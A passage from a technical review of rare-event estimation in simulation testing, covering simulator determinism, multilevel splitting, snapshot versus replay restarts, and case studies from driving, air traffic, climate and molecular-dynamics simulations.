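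Their measure of similarity may exaggerate the later divergence. It gives each pair of readings or commands a similarity between 0 and 1 and multiplies the values together. After 12 seconds, the average for CARLA had fallen below 10%. At 20 steps a second, with one observation and one command per step, that is a product of 480 numbers, so an average similarity of 99.5% per pair is enough to bring it down to about 9%. The measure shows that the runs were not identical, which matters for exact replay, but it is little help in judging whether they would fail equally often.

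MetaDrive, a simpler driving simulator, gave much more repeatable results. In the 2025 experiment, none of 200 scenarios was flaky, and the researchers called the simulator fully deterministic after comparing all vehicle paths. They first had to rebuild the environment before each scenario, because leftover state kept MetaDrive from initialising properly when they ran several in a row. The follow-up found 3 flaky scenarios among 1,000 and some divergence in the step-by-step records of 71 out of 1,500. Osikowicz and colleagues caution against ranking the two simulators by these results, because they used different drivers and scenarios.

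### Separating the controller from the platform

Repeated runs can differ because the controller makes random choices, even in a deterministic simulator, or because the simulation platform itself varies. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) uses one system of each kind. The first runs in a deterministic simulator and assigns lifts to waiting passengers using a genetic algorithm, a search method that makes random changes to candidate solutions. The second is a small rover driven by a neural network in the Gazebo simulator. Its runs vary mainly because of the platform, including physics calculations, image processing and delays in the messages between its programs.

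Valle and colleagues wanted to shorten long test inputs that lead to a failure. The standard method, delta debugging, removes part of the input, runs the rest and keeps the shorter version if the failure still occurs. When results vary randomly between runs, one run is not enough to decide, so they repeat the runs and compare the results statistically. The shortened inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. They attribute this to removing parts that added incidental variation. Some of the improvement may also come from selection, since the method keeps the versions that reproduce the failure when tested.

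For splitting, the lift controller's random choices belong to the nominal model, and offspring need new ones. The rover's variation is harder to control because no single seed covers all of it. A tester with a system that contains both kinds can separate them by running several controller seeds and repeating each seed several times. If $Y$ is the score of an episode, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid \text{seed})\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \text{seed}]\big).$$

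The first term is the average variance among runs with the same seed, and the second is the variance that the seed explains. If the overall variance is 4.0 and the average variance within a seed is 0.4, the platform and any random choices that the seed does not control account for 10% of the variance. Without repeated runs of the same seed, the tester might attribute all of the variance to the controller.

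Language models can combine both kinds of variation. At a temperature above zero, the model samples each token, a word or part of a word, at random. At temperature zero it always takes the token with the highest score, so the same context should always produce the same reply. But a server usually processes several requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers. Many models also use a 16-bit format, bfloat16, in which neighbouring values around 12 are 0.0625 apart. If the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding differences from a different order of addition can reverse their ranking, and the model then generates all later tokens from a different text.

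Such reversals can be rare per token and still common in a long episode. If one token in 10,000 changed, a 500-token reply would match the original about 95% of the time, but a replay of many such replies would rarely match throughout.

The tester can measure this by sending one saved context many times and counting the different replies. Server load may affect the replies, so the tester should spread the requests over busy and quiet hours. Comparing only the resulting actions is also useful, because two differently worded replies may lead to the same action.

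### What identical results can rule out

Repeats can prove that a simulator varies, but no number of identical runs proves that it is deterministic. They do put a limit on how often it is likely to diverge. Suppose that each run has probability $q$ of departing from the usual episode, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no divergence in $n$ runs is $(1-q)^n$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of $q$ at which this equals 5%:

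$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If 1,000 runs all give identical results, the divergence rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the 95% upper confidence limit). After ten identical runs the limit is 26%, and lowering it to one in a million would take about three million runs. In one trial, Chance and colleagues saw three of 1,000 runs deviate, a rate of 0.3%. At that rate, they would have had a 74% chance of seeing no deviation if they had stopped after 100 runs.

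In MetaDrive, for example, finding no flaky scenarios in 200 is consistent with a true share of up to 1.5%, well above the 0.3% found in the follow-up. At 0.3%, a sample of 200 would contain no flaky scenarios 55% of the time. Chance does not explain the difference in the step-by-step records as easily. If 4.7% of scenarios diverge, as in the follow-up, the probability of finding none in 200 is below 1 in 10,000. The earlier check compared vehicle paths, whereas the follow-up compared sensor readings and commands and may have detected differences that never affected the paths.

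With a fixed number of runs, a tester can repeat a few scenarios many times or many scenarios a few times. Chance and colleagues could detect rare deviations, but only at one junction. The later studies covered far more situations but could easily miss variation within each one. A scenario that fails in 1% of runs will pass ten times in a row about 90% of the time. In the CARLA autopilot tests by Amini and colleagues, comparing two runs identified 37% of the tests whose scores varied noticeably over ten runs, and comparing four identified 66%. More than ten runs would probably have revealed more such tests.

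Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before a main experiment. These 300 runs take about 25 hours if each lasts five minutes. Even if every run agreed with the usual episode for its scenario, the average divergence rate across those 30 scenarios could still be 1%. The runs would put a weaker limit on the rate for scenarios outside the sample.

The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble the runs in the real experiment. A thousand repeats on an idle computer are weak evidence of how a simulator will behave when it shares a busy machine with 20 copies of itself. The choice of episodes matters just as much. Suppose a simulator diverges only after two cars touch, which happens in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary episodes. A sample of 1,000 ordinary episodes would contain no contact 90% of the time, so even many repeats of each would probably show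 perfect agreement. At the highest levels of a splitting experiment, most episodes might involve contact. The tester should therefore include episodes from those levels and run the repeats under the same load as the main experiment.

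## Studies that branched simulations mid-episode

Researchers have branched simulations of road traffic, air traffic, weather and chemistry mid-episode. Their simulators differ in what a saved state contains and in what makes copies restarted from that state diverge, and both affect the accuracy of the estimates.

### A lane change with an unreliable detector

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, estimated how often an automated car breaks traffic rules during a lane change. A stationary obstacle blocks the car's lane, and two other vehicles cut in along fixed paths. Each episode lasts 40 steps of 0.1 seconds.

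All the randomness is in the car's perception. The simulator replaces lidar data with a statistical model of a lidar detector's errors, fitted to 65,500 entries from a public driving dataset. At each step, the model randomly samples whether the detector misses each vehicle and how far it misplaces the ones it finds. A tracker turns the detections into estimated positions, and a controller uses them to plan the car's movements.

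The level function comes from signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about values that change over time. Each rule has a robustness value, which is positive while the car follows the rule and negative once the car has broken it. For example, if the rule is to stay at least 10 metres behind the vehicle in front and the gaps so far are 18, 14, 12 and 15 metres, the robustness after each step is the smallest margin so far, which gives 8, 4, 2 and 2. The levels therefore decrease towards failure, which is below zero.

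Innes and Ramamoorthy used adaptive splitting with 250 episodes. In each round, they discarded the 25 safest and replaced them with copies of the remaining episodes. New perception errors made the copies differ from the originals after the branch point. The table compares their estimated failure rates, averaged over five repetitions, with the failure rates in 100,000 ordinary episodes.

| Rule | Splitting | 250 ordinary episodes | Reference |
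|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | $8.8 \times 10^{-3}$ (± $6.2 \times 10^{-3}$) | $1.2 \times 10^{-2}$ (± $4.0 \times 10^{-3}$) | $9.1 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$ (± $2.1 \times 10^{-3}$) | 0 | $2.0 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Do not hold up traffic | $4.7 \times 10^{-3}$ (± $3.4 \times 10^{-3}$) | 0 | $3.6 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | $3.5 \times 10^{-4}$ (± $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$) | 0 | $4.8 \times 10^{-5}$ |

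For the first three rules, the averages are within about a third of the reference values. Importance sampling with a trained neural network did far worse, estimating the failure rate for the second rule at $7.6 \times 10^{-22}$.

Single splitting estimates were much less reliable than the averages. If the spreads are standard deviations, they are 70%, 140% and 72% of the average for the first three rules, while the idealised error for 250 runs is about 15%. The comparison with 250 ordinary episodes also favours splitting unfairly, because splitting needs roughly 1,400 to 1,700 runs to reach these probabilities when it discards a tenth of the runs per round, although the replacements start partway through an episode. Even if the average replacement covered only half an episode, crude Monte Carlo with the same computing time would have relative errors of about 37%, 71% and 55%. The study therefore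 does not show an advantage over crude Monte Carlo at these failure rates.

### The overestimate for the rarest rule

For the rule with the rarest failures, where splitting should help most, the splitting estimate is seven times the reference value. The reference value is based on only about five failures, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, roughly $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$, is a third of the splitting estimate.

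The reported spread of $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$ does not help explain the gap, because it cannot be a standard deviation. Five non-negative estimates that average $3.5 \times 10^{-4}$ have a standard deviation of at most $7.8 \times 10^{-4}$. The reported spread is about five times the average, so it would fit one large estimate and four zeros. An estimator that is right on average but usually too low can easily produce such a set.

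Extinction may also have contributed. Innes and Ramamoorthy tried discarding between 2 and 225 runs per round, and for the rarest rule, discarding very few or very many often led to rounds in which all runs had the same score. A copy starts with its parent's score at the branch point and improves on it only if the new perception errors cause something worse before the four seconds are over. The errors first have to change the tracker's estimate, then the controller's plan and finally the car's motion, so a copy that branches late in the episode has little time to improve.

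The average is right only if extinct repetitions count as zero. If six out of seven repetitions went extinct, and a tester kept running more until five had succeeded and averaged only those five, the average would be seven times too high. The paper does not explain how it counted extinct repetitions.

An incomplete snapshot is another possible cause. The published algorithm copies the parent's trajectory (the vehicles' states and the car's actions) and its robustness values, but does not mention the tracker's memory. The tracker estimates whether each vehicle will stay in its lane or move left or right, based on all earlier detections, which the trajectory does not contain. The program may well copy the tracker anyway. If it reset the tracker, every copy would have less information about the traffic than its parent did and would probably break rules more often. This bias would build up over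 the rounds and be largest for the rule broken least often. The snapshot also needs to include the controller's previous plan if the controller starts each new plan from it.

The rule monitor's output also depends on earlier events. After another vehicle cuts in, the safe-distance rule gives the car a set time to restore the gap, so a copy of the simulation needs a record of recent cut-ins. Innes and Ramamoorthy store the monitor's partial results at every step. This also saves computing time, since a copy can reuse its parent's results up to the branch point.

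### Collision risk with interacting particles

In *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness*, Zaker, Blom and colleagues (2024) studied two automated vehicles that move into the same empty lane from opposite sides. One can notice the other. After a reaction delay, it calculates the time to collision and returns to its own lane if that time is 10 seconds or less.

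The method is fixed-effort splitting with six levels, although Zaker and colleagues call it an interacting particle system and each run a particle. Each vehicle has a series of ellipses around it, and a particle reaches a level when the two vehicles' ellipses of that size touch. A particle contains:

- the time
- each vehicle's driving mode, such as changing lanes or returning
- each vehicle's position, heading, sideways speed and turning rate
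- what the first vehicle believes about the second, and how long ago it noticed it
- a countdown to the next random event

The full state consists of about 15 numbers, the countdown and a few labels. The researchers could list all of it, including the agent's memory, because they wrote the whole model as equations.

To duplicate the particles, the program copies every survivor equally often and fills the remaining places at random.

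The countdown starts at a random value from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and falls at the current rate of events. When it reaches zero, the event happens. Copies that kept their parent's countdown would tend to react at about the same moment, so the program draws a new one for each copy at every level. This is correct because the remaining countdown has the same distribution as a new draw (the exponential distribution is memoryless).

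The reaction delay is not memoryless. A vehicle becomes more likely to react the longer it has waited, so the particle must include the time since the vehicle noticed the other one. With the study's settings, a vehicle that has already waited 0.6 seconds has a 54% chance of not reacting in the next 0.3 seconds. If a restore reset the waiting time to zero, that chance would be 88%, and the copies would collide too often.

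New countdowns also let the simulations reach very long delays. In the hardest of the five settings, the estimated collision probability was $5.4 \times 10^{-7}$. If the delay alone decided the outcome, a collision this rare would require a delay of more than 3.2 seconds. If 100 delays were each drawn once and then kept, the longest would typically be under two seconds.

In the two easiest settings, splitting estimated collision probabilities of $1.9 \times 10^{-4}$ and $8.6 \times 10^{-5}$, close to the crude Monte Carlo estimates of $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$ and $7.9 \times 10^{-5}$. In the other three, crude Monte Carlo found no collisions. Zaker and colleagues take this as evidence that splitting is more precise, but they don't report how many episodes they ran for crude Monte Carlo. They used 100 trials with 100 particles each, but crude Monte Carlo cannot have used 10,000 episodes, because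 even one collision would then give $10^{-4}$, which is more than the reported $7.9 \times 10^{-5}$. Both crude estimates fit a million episodes exactly, with 180 and 79 collisions.

In the third setting, splitting gave $7.6 \times 10^{-6}$, so a million episodes should have contained seven or eight collisions. The probability of finding none is about 1 in 2,000. Either the crude simulation was shorter in that setting or the splitting estimate is too high. The spread over the 100 trials would help to decide, but the results table gives only averages.

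This line of work began with studies of air traffic. Zaker and colleagues cite two, from 2006 and 2007, in which Henk Blom and others applied interacting particles to free flight, a proposed system in which crews choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Zaker and colleagues take the redrawn countdown from a 2023 study by Ma and Blom, who showed that it makes the particles more varied at higher levels.

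### Rare random jumps

Giving each copy a new countdown to an event helps little if the event is unlikely to happen before the episode ends. Suppose a cooling pump breaks down once every 100,000 seconds on average, an episode has 100 seconds left, and everything else is deterministic. Of 1,000 copies, on average only one will have a breakdown, and the rest will repeat the same run. There is a 37% chance that none will have a breakdown.

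The tester can force the breakdown instead, as radiation-transport programs do with particle collisions. Let $\lambda$ be the breakdown rate and $t$ the remaining time. One run continues without a breakdown. In $n$ further runs, the pump breaks at a random time within the remaining period. The probability of failure from the saved state is then estimated by

$$\hat h = e^{-\lambda t}F_0 + \big(1-e^{-\lambda t}\big)\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i,$$

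where $F_0$ is 1 if the run without a breakdown fails and 0 otherwise, and $F_i$ is the same for the $i$th run with one. The breakdown times have to follow the exponential distribution restricted to the remaining period:

$$s_i = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\!\big(1-U_i(1-e^{-\lambda t})\big),$$

with $U_i$ uniform between 0 and 1. After the forced breakdown, the run continues under the nominal model, so a second breakdown elsewhere occurs at its normal rate.

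Suppose that a breakdown leads to failure only if it happens in the first 40 seconds, and that the probability of a breakdown in that time is about 0.0004. With 1,000 ordinary copies, the relative error is 158%, and two-thirds of experiments give an estimate of zero. With one copy that has no breakdown and 999 that are forced to have one, the error is about 4%. If there are further levels, each copy must keep its weight, because the forced copies represent only 0.1% of the probability.

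To force a jump, the tester must know the rate of the event and be able to set when it happens in the simulator, whereas an ordinary restart needs only a new seed. If the rate changes during the episode, the tester can take the rates needed for the calculation from the run without a breakdown.

### Heat waves in a deterministic climate model

Many climate models have no random events, so exact copies of a saved state would never diverge. But the models are chaotic, so tiny differences between two runs grow until their weather is unrelated.

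Ragone, Wouters and Bouchet (2017), in *Computation of extreme heat waves in climate models*, used this to study 90-day heat waves in western Europe. Their model, Plasim, has about 100,000 variables and a time step of 30 minutes. They copied runs every eight days instead of at levels. At each of these times, a run $n$ received the weight

$$W_n = \frac{e^{kA_n}}{\tfrac1N\sum_j e^{kA_j}},$$

where $A_n$ is its temperature anomaly summed over the last eight days, and $k$ sets how strongly the selection favours heat. A run with weight 2.3 continued as two copies with probability 0.7 and as three with probability 0.3. A run with weight 0.4 ended with probability 0.6. Random additions or removals then restored the original number of runs. Dividing by the accumulated weights afterwards corrects for the selection.

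Before continuing the copies, the researchers added small random numbers to the surface pressure field, changing it by about 0.0075% on average. A total of some 1,000 years of simulation produced heat waves with return times, the average intervals between such events, of one to ten million years. An ordinary 1,000-year simulation contained a single 90-day heat wave of more than 2 °C above average, while one experiment with strong selection contained several hundred and required a fraction of the computation.

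The size of the gain depends on the comparison. The paper's abstract gives more than two orders of magnitude, and its section on return times gives more than three. The later *Computation of extremes values of time averaged observables in climate models* (2019) gives two to three.

The pressure perturbation is not part of the nominal model, so in principle it biases the results. Ragone and colleagues expect an error of about the same relative size as the perturbation, far below the sampling error. They assume that the long-run statistics of a chaotic system respond in proportion to a small disturbance, and do not measure the error separately. The error may be somewhat larger for rare events, but probably not by much. For example, shifting a normal distribution by 0.0001 standard deviations changes the probability of exceeding five standard deviations by only 0.05%.

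The results agree with the ordinary simulation for return times between 10 and 300 years. Nobody can run the model long enough to check the results for million-year events directly.

The argument depends on the simulation being chaotic, so that tiny changes grow into large ones. If a car is braking on an empty road, moving it by a hundredth of a millimetre only shifts its stopping point by the same amount. A nudge large enough to change the outcome would also change the failure rate.

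### Events that pass before the copies separate

Chaos also takes time to amplify a small disturbance. If differences between runs doubled every two days, a disturbance of one part in 10,000 would take about 27 days to reach full size. A 90-day heat wave lasts long enough for that, but a rainstorm does not.

Finkel and O'Gorman (2024), in *Bringing statistics to storylines*, examined this problem in Lorenz-96, a small model of waves travelling around a circle of latitude. Its 40 variables obey

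$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = x_{k-1}(x_{k+1}-x_{k-2}) - x_k + F_k,$$

where $F_k$ is a constant plus random forcing of adjustable strength. The rare event is an unusually high wave at one location. One time unit corresponds to about five days, and a wave passes roughly every two units.

With strong forcing, standard adaptive splitting worked well. Finkel and O'Gorman ran it 56 times, each with 128 initial simulations and 896 replacements. The combined results took about 340,000 units of simulation and were accurate for return times of up to ten million time units. With weak forcing, the method failed. Copies made when the wave crossed the level had barely begun to differ from their parents by the time it peaked, so they mostly repeated the same event.

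The remedy is to branch up to two time units earlier, so that the copy has time to develop its own wave. Some copies never reach the level, so the program rejects them and counts the parent again. This method improved on ordinary simulation by a factor of about ten, a much smaller gain than in the heat-wave study.

In the earlier random walk, branching one step early halved the estimate because half of the offspring had not reached the level. The rejection step replaces each of those offspring with its parent, which makes the estimate correct again.

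In the random walk, every run that reaches the level does so at the first step, so all of them branch at the same time. But when the branch time depends on when the parent crossed the level, a simple accept-or-reject rule is not exact in general. A parent that crosses early can produce a copy that crosses late, but the reverse may be impossible because the parent branches too late. A comparison with a long ordinary simulation, such as the one Finkel and O'Gorman ran, is therefore necessary.

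They also avoid one-off perturbations, because the weak forcing is part of the nominal model. A simulation of 1.28 million time units for each setting tested whether the forced model still behaves like the deterministic one. The distribution of wave heights hardly changed once the forcing was weak enough, even for rare heights.

A tester could use the same approach for failures that develop quickly. If the level function rises only after a robot has begun to slip, new sensor noise from that moment may come too late to change the outcome.

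### Restart files in molecular dynamics

Molecular-dynamics programs calculate the motion of atoms, for example to estimate how often a protein folds or a drug molecule leaves its binding site. Packages such as GROMACS and LAMMPS regularly write restart files so that a long calculation can resume after a crash. Researchers use the same files for splitting. A separate script runs the package for a short period, reads the positions, computes the score and starts several new runs from the file. Researchers therefore do not have to change the package or understand its code.

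A restart file typically holds the positions and velocities of all atoms, the size of the simulated box and the variables that control temperature and pressure. Many simulations include small random forces that represent the surrounding liquid, and these make the copies diverge as long as the script gives each copy its own random seed. In a simulation without random forces, researchers can change the velocities slightly, as in the climate model.

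Drawing completely new velocities is riskier, because it discards part of the state. A molecule on its way over an energy barrier may turn back if its velocity changes. This hardly matters in a thick liquid, where collisions erase the old velocity almost at once, but it could bias the estimate badly in a gas.

Packages usually write their files at fixed intervals, such as every 1,000 steps, so a run may cross a level between two files. The script can handle this by computing the score only when the package writes a file. The run then branches from the first saved state past the level, and the estimate remains right on average as long as the script also checks for failure only at those times. However, the script misses any failure that begins and ends between two files. Testers can use the same method with any simulator whose snapshots are too slow to take at every step.

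### Simulators missing from these studies

The driving, collision and weather studies had several advantages in common.

| Study | What a copy starts from | What separates the copies | Comparison with ordinary simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innes and Ramamoorthy | Vehicle states, actions and rule scores | New perception errors at every step | Close for three rules, seven times too high for the rarest |
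| Zaker and colleagues | About 15 numbers, driving modes and a new countdown | Random motion and reaction delays | Close in two settings, no collisions to compare in three |
| Ragone and colleagues | The state of the climate model | A small perturbation that chaos enlarges | Close for return times of 10 to 300 years |
| Finkel and O'Gorman | 40 numbers and the earlier forcing | Weak random forcing | Close with strong forcing, gain of about ten with early branching |

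In each case, the physical state was stored as numbers that the researchers could read and write directly. The copies had a source of variation after the branch point, and the score could rise gradually towards the event. Splitting worked less well where the copies had too little time to separate, as with the rarest traffic rule and the short-lived waves.

None of these studies used a game-engine simulator such as CARLA or a physics engine that does not expose its contact data. None rendered camera images during the episode or tested an agent that was built on a language model or depended on outside services. The automated vehicles were small programs whose memory fits in the same saved state as the rest of the simulation. Snapshots are most likely to miss part of the state in the kinds of systems these studies left out, so the gains reported for heat waves and traffic models are weak evidence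 that splitting would work there.

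## Restarting by replay when the state cannot be saved

If a simulator has no usable snapshot, the tester can return to a branch point by rerunning the episode from its start with the same random numbers. Adaptive stress testing, which searches simulations for likely failures, already does this, and splitting can use the same interface.

### The seed-action simulator

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the software as a compiled binary, which the researchers could initialise and advance one step at a time. They could not read or set the internal state it kept between steps, so a snapshot of the aircraft alone would have been incomplete.

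They placed the binary inside what they call a seed-action simulator, which hides its state, updates it in place and accepts a new seed at every step. It has three functions:

- `Initialize` returns the simulator to a fixed starting state.
- `Step` takes a seed, sets the random number generator with it, draws the disturbances and advances the simulation by one step. It returns the probability density of the draw, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance, which measures how close the simulation is to failure.
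- `IsTerminal` reports whether the episode has ended, either in failure or at the time limit.

If all randomness comes from this generator, the same seeds always lead to the same state. To return to step 30, the tester calls `Initialize` and then calls `Step` with the first 30 recorded seeds. This reproduces the binary's internal state without anyone having to see it.

Replay also helps with simulators whose source code is available, because setting one global seed is usually easier than collecting the state of many separate modules.

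Exact replay was practical for ACAS X because only the pilots' own manoeuvres were random in the simulation. The sensors had no noise, and the pilots obeyed each instruction after a fixed delay.

### A search for the likeliest failure

Lee and colleagues did not use replay to estimate a failure rate. Their program chooses seeds by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of seed sequences and returns most often to the promising ones. It looks for the failing path with the highest probability density,

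$$\max_{x_0,x_1,\dots}\ \prod_t p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{among paths that end in failure},$$

where $x_t$ is the disturbance and $s_t$ the state at step $t$. The failure probability is the total over all failing paths:

$$p=\int_{\text{failing paths}}\ \prod_t p(x_t\mid s_t)\,dx.$$

The most likely failing path may contribute very little to the total failure probability. Suppose the disturbances are discrete, one failing path has a probability of $10^{-6}$, and 1,000 others have a probability of $10^{-7}$ each. The search should return the first path, which accounts for about 1% of the total.

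Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 iterations for each. The search found a near mid-air collision, with the aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, in 18 of them, so its success rate was 18%. They also quote an ordinary simulation study by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, in which a later version of ACAS X had near collisions in about 0.017% of nearly six million encounters. The two sets of encounters differ, but most of the thousandfold gap arises because the search picks the pilots' manoeuvres to cause near collisions.

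The percentage of hits in a search also changes as the search learns. Elhagrasy, Hill and Ivanov (2026), in *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification*, used a seed-action simulator to plan stress tests for computer chips. A test counts as a hit if it wears the chip enough to measure its ageing without destroying it. Across 5,000 iterations, the hit rate rose from 20% in the first 500 to 54% in the last 500, compared with 16% for randomly chosen tests. These rates describe the tests that were chosen, so they don't show how often chips fail in use.

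Some versions of adaptive stress testing do not use probability. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) keeps the three functions but replaces the probability in the reward with a score for how dangerous each situation looks to people, so the reward no longer favors likely failures.

### Splitting through the same interface

For splitting, the seeds have to be random instead of chosen by a search. With a uniformly random seed, `Step` draws its disturbances from the nominal model, so a run with new random seeds at every step is an ordinary episode. The procedure is then:

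1. Run $N$ episodes with a new random seed at each step. Record the seeds and the score after each step.
2. Set the level, and find the step $t$ at which each successful run first passed it.
3. For each offspring, call `Initialize` and replay the parent's first $t$ seeds.
4. Continue with new random seeds, generated as described earlier for offspring of a snapshot.
5. Store the old and new seeds together, so that the offspring can become a parent at the next level.

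Some simulators accept the disturbances themselves instead of seeds. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) simulates a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, where the disturbances at each step are the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. The tester can replay these disturbances up to the branch point and draw new ones from the nominal model afterwards. Unlike seeds, the new disturbances should not be drawn uniformly from their whole range, because strong accelerations would then be far too common.

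If the starting conditions are random too, the record must include them. Lee and colleagues draw the aircraft's starting positions once and keep them fixed during a search, so splitting from them would estimate the failure probability for that one encounter. To cover all encounters, `Initialize` would have to accept a seed for the starting positions. Elhagrasy and colleagues use a master seed to generate the hidden properties of each chip. They compute measurement noise from the episode's seed, the step number and the chosen stress, which makes replay exact. For splitting, the noise calculation would also need a number for each offspring, as with the counter-based generators described earlier.

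Replay needs very little storage because the tester can return to any step without having saved a snapshot of it. A 50-step episode with one 32-bit seed per step takes 200 bytes. In the earlier adaptive example, the seeds for all 14,800 runs would take about 3 MB and replace nearly 600,000 snapshots.

### The cost of running the beginning again

Suppose that an episode has $T$ steps and the tester branches it at step $t$. Continuing from a snapshot takes $T-t$ steps. Replay takes $t$ steps to return to the branch point and $T-t$ more to finish, or $T$ in total. The ratio is

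$$\frac{T}{T-t}=\frac{1}{1-t/T}.$$

| Branch point | Cost of replay relative to a snapshot |
|---|---|
| 50% of the episode | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

The ratio for a whole experiment is lower, because the initial episodes take the same number of steps with either method and some branch points come early. In the example with six levels and 1,000 runs per stage, suppose the offspring start at 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of the episode and every run continues to the end. The experiment then takes as many steps as 3,000 full episodes with snapshots and 6,000 with replay, a ratio of 2.

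A run restarted by replay never takes more computation than one full episode, so splitting by replay keeps the advantage over crude Monte Carlo calculated earlier, about 3,000-fold at $p=10^{-6}$ and 12-fold at $p=10^{-3}$.

These figures are in simulation steps. Koren and colleagues also measure computation in calls to `Step`, because these calls took most of the computing time in their experiments. Replay can be faster if saving and restoring are slow. In the earlier example, where a restore took 20 seconds and a run took two, replay would be much faster unless `Initialize` had to reload the same large scene.

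When the agent is slower than its environment, combining saving with replay works well. Suppose that a language model takes five seconds to choose each of 100 actions and the environment takes half a second to carry each one out. Replaying both the model and the environment to step 90 takes 495 seconds. Restoring the model's saved context and replaying only the recorded actions in the environment takes 45 seconds. The last ten steps take another 55 seconds, so the copy takes 100 seconds in total, compared with 55 from a full snapshot.

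### When a replay diverges

At the 0.3% divergence rate of the CARLA trial described earlier, 10,000 replays would produce about 30 wrong branch points, usually between 20 and 40.

The tester can keep a diverged run and continue it, discard it, or replay the parent again until the result matches. Suppose first that the tester keeps it. Let $\delta$ be the share of replays that diverge, $\bar h$ the average failure probability from the correct branch points, and $\bar h'$ the average from the wrong ones. If divergence is equally likely at every branch point, the expected fraction of failures is

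$$(1-\delta)\,\bar h+\delta\,\bar h',$$

and the relative bias is

$$\delta\left(\frac{\bar h'}{\bar h}-1\right).$$

If the wrong branch points are all harmless, the estimate is only 0.3% too low, but if they are much more dangerous than the correct ones, the bias can be large even though $\delta$ is small.

Divergence may also be more common at some branch points than at others. Suppose a robot is touching a glass at 1% of the branch points, and the probability that it breaks the glass from there is 0.8. At the other 99%, the probability is 0.002. The correct average is 0.00998. The table shows the average result of 10,000 replays if 30 of them diverge.

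| Which replays diverge | Keep | Discard | Retry until it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 30, which end up without contact | 0.2% too low | Correct | Correct |
| A random 30, which end up in contact | 24% too high | Correct | Correct |
| 30 of the 100 with contact, which lose it | 24% too low | 24% too low | Correct |

Discarding diverged replays is safe if a replay is equally likely to diverge at dangerous and harmless branch points. Otherwise, it removes some branch points more often than others. The third row is the most realistic because physics engines tend to be least repeatable during contact. Retrying is correct in all three cases because every branch point gets its planned number of copies. In the third row, this takes only about 43 extra replays.

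Retrying fails if the parent's own run diverged. Its seeds normally lead to a different episode, so almost no replay will match. Splitting can make such parents common. Suppose that 1% of normal runs reach the first level, but half of the diverged runs do. Of 10,000 initial episodes, about 100 normal and 15 diverged runs will reach the level, so 13% of the parents will be diverged runs, although only 0.3% of all runs diverge. Even if exactly the same divergence recurred in 0.3% of attempts, a match would take 333 attempts on average.

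A tester who considers divergence an artefact can leave these parents out of both the copying and the count of successful runs. The estimate then covers only failures that occur without a divergence. If the divergence is part of the system under test, such as a delay that also occurs in real use, leaving these parents out makes the estimate too low.

Some simulators never repeat an episode exactly, as the later CARLA study by Osikowicz and colleagues showed. The tester could accept replays that stay close to the original, for instance within a centimetre, but this works only if such small differences hardly change the chance of failure, and just before a near miss, a centimetre may change the outcome. If no suitable tolerance exists, the tester has to treat the simulator as one that can only run whole episodes.

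### Checking each replay

To detect a divergence, the tester needs a record of the parent's run. If the state is readable, the program can store a hash of it at every step. A hash is a short number that almost certainly changes if any part of the state changes, and eight bytes per step are enough. The program can also save time by comparing hashes during the replay and stopping at the first difference.

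If the state is hidden, the program can compare outputs instead. The seed-action simulator returns a probability density and a miss distance at every step, and a divergence in the aircraft's motion would normally change at least one of them. This comparison would not detect a difference in the binary's memory that had not yet affected its advice.

A much weaker check is to confirm only that the replay has passed the level again. Two pairs of aircraft at the same distance can have very different prospects, so a tester who retried until the score passed the level would accept some wrong branch points. Comparing the exact score at every step makes this mistake far less likely.

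*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) uses replay to grade coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. The exam has 1,156 tasks with simulated robots. In its Privileged Setting, the agent can experiment freely with the simulator before submitting a list of robot actions. The grading program rebuilds the scene in a new process, compares a hash of the starting state with a stored one, replays the actions and checks whether the robot has completed the task.

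When they build a task, the researchers also check whether new replays of the same actions end in the same final state. Four groups of tasks do not replay bit for bit. All four run on NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, whose PhysX engine has the contact problems described earlier. For these tasks, the program makes up to three replays and passes the agent if any of them succeeds. A few tasks, such as those with cloth and liquids simulated on a graphics processor, do not replay reliably, so the program grades only the live episode.

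Splitting could adopt the check of the starting state, which catches a wrong scene before the replay starts. Passing the agent if any replay succeeds is reasonable in an exam meant to test whether it found a solution. But counting a failure if any replay fails would inflate the estimated failure probability, just as keeping the worst of several runs does. In splitting, the decision to retry may therefore depend only on what happened up to the branch point.

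### Restoring and replaying in search programs

Search programs for games, robots and websites also return to earlier states, some by restoring a saved state and others by replaying the steps that led to it. The figures that follow measure how well these searches work, not failure probabilities.

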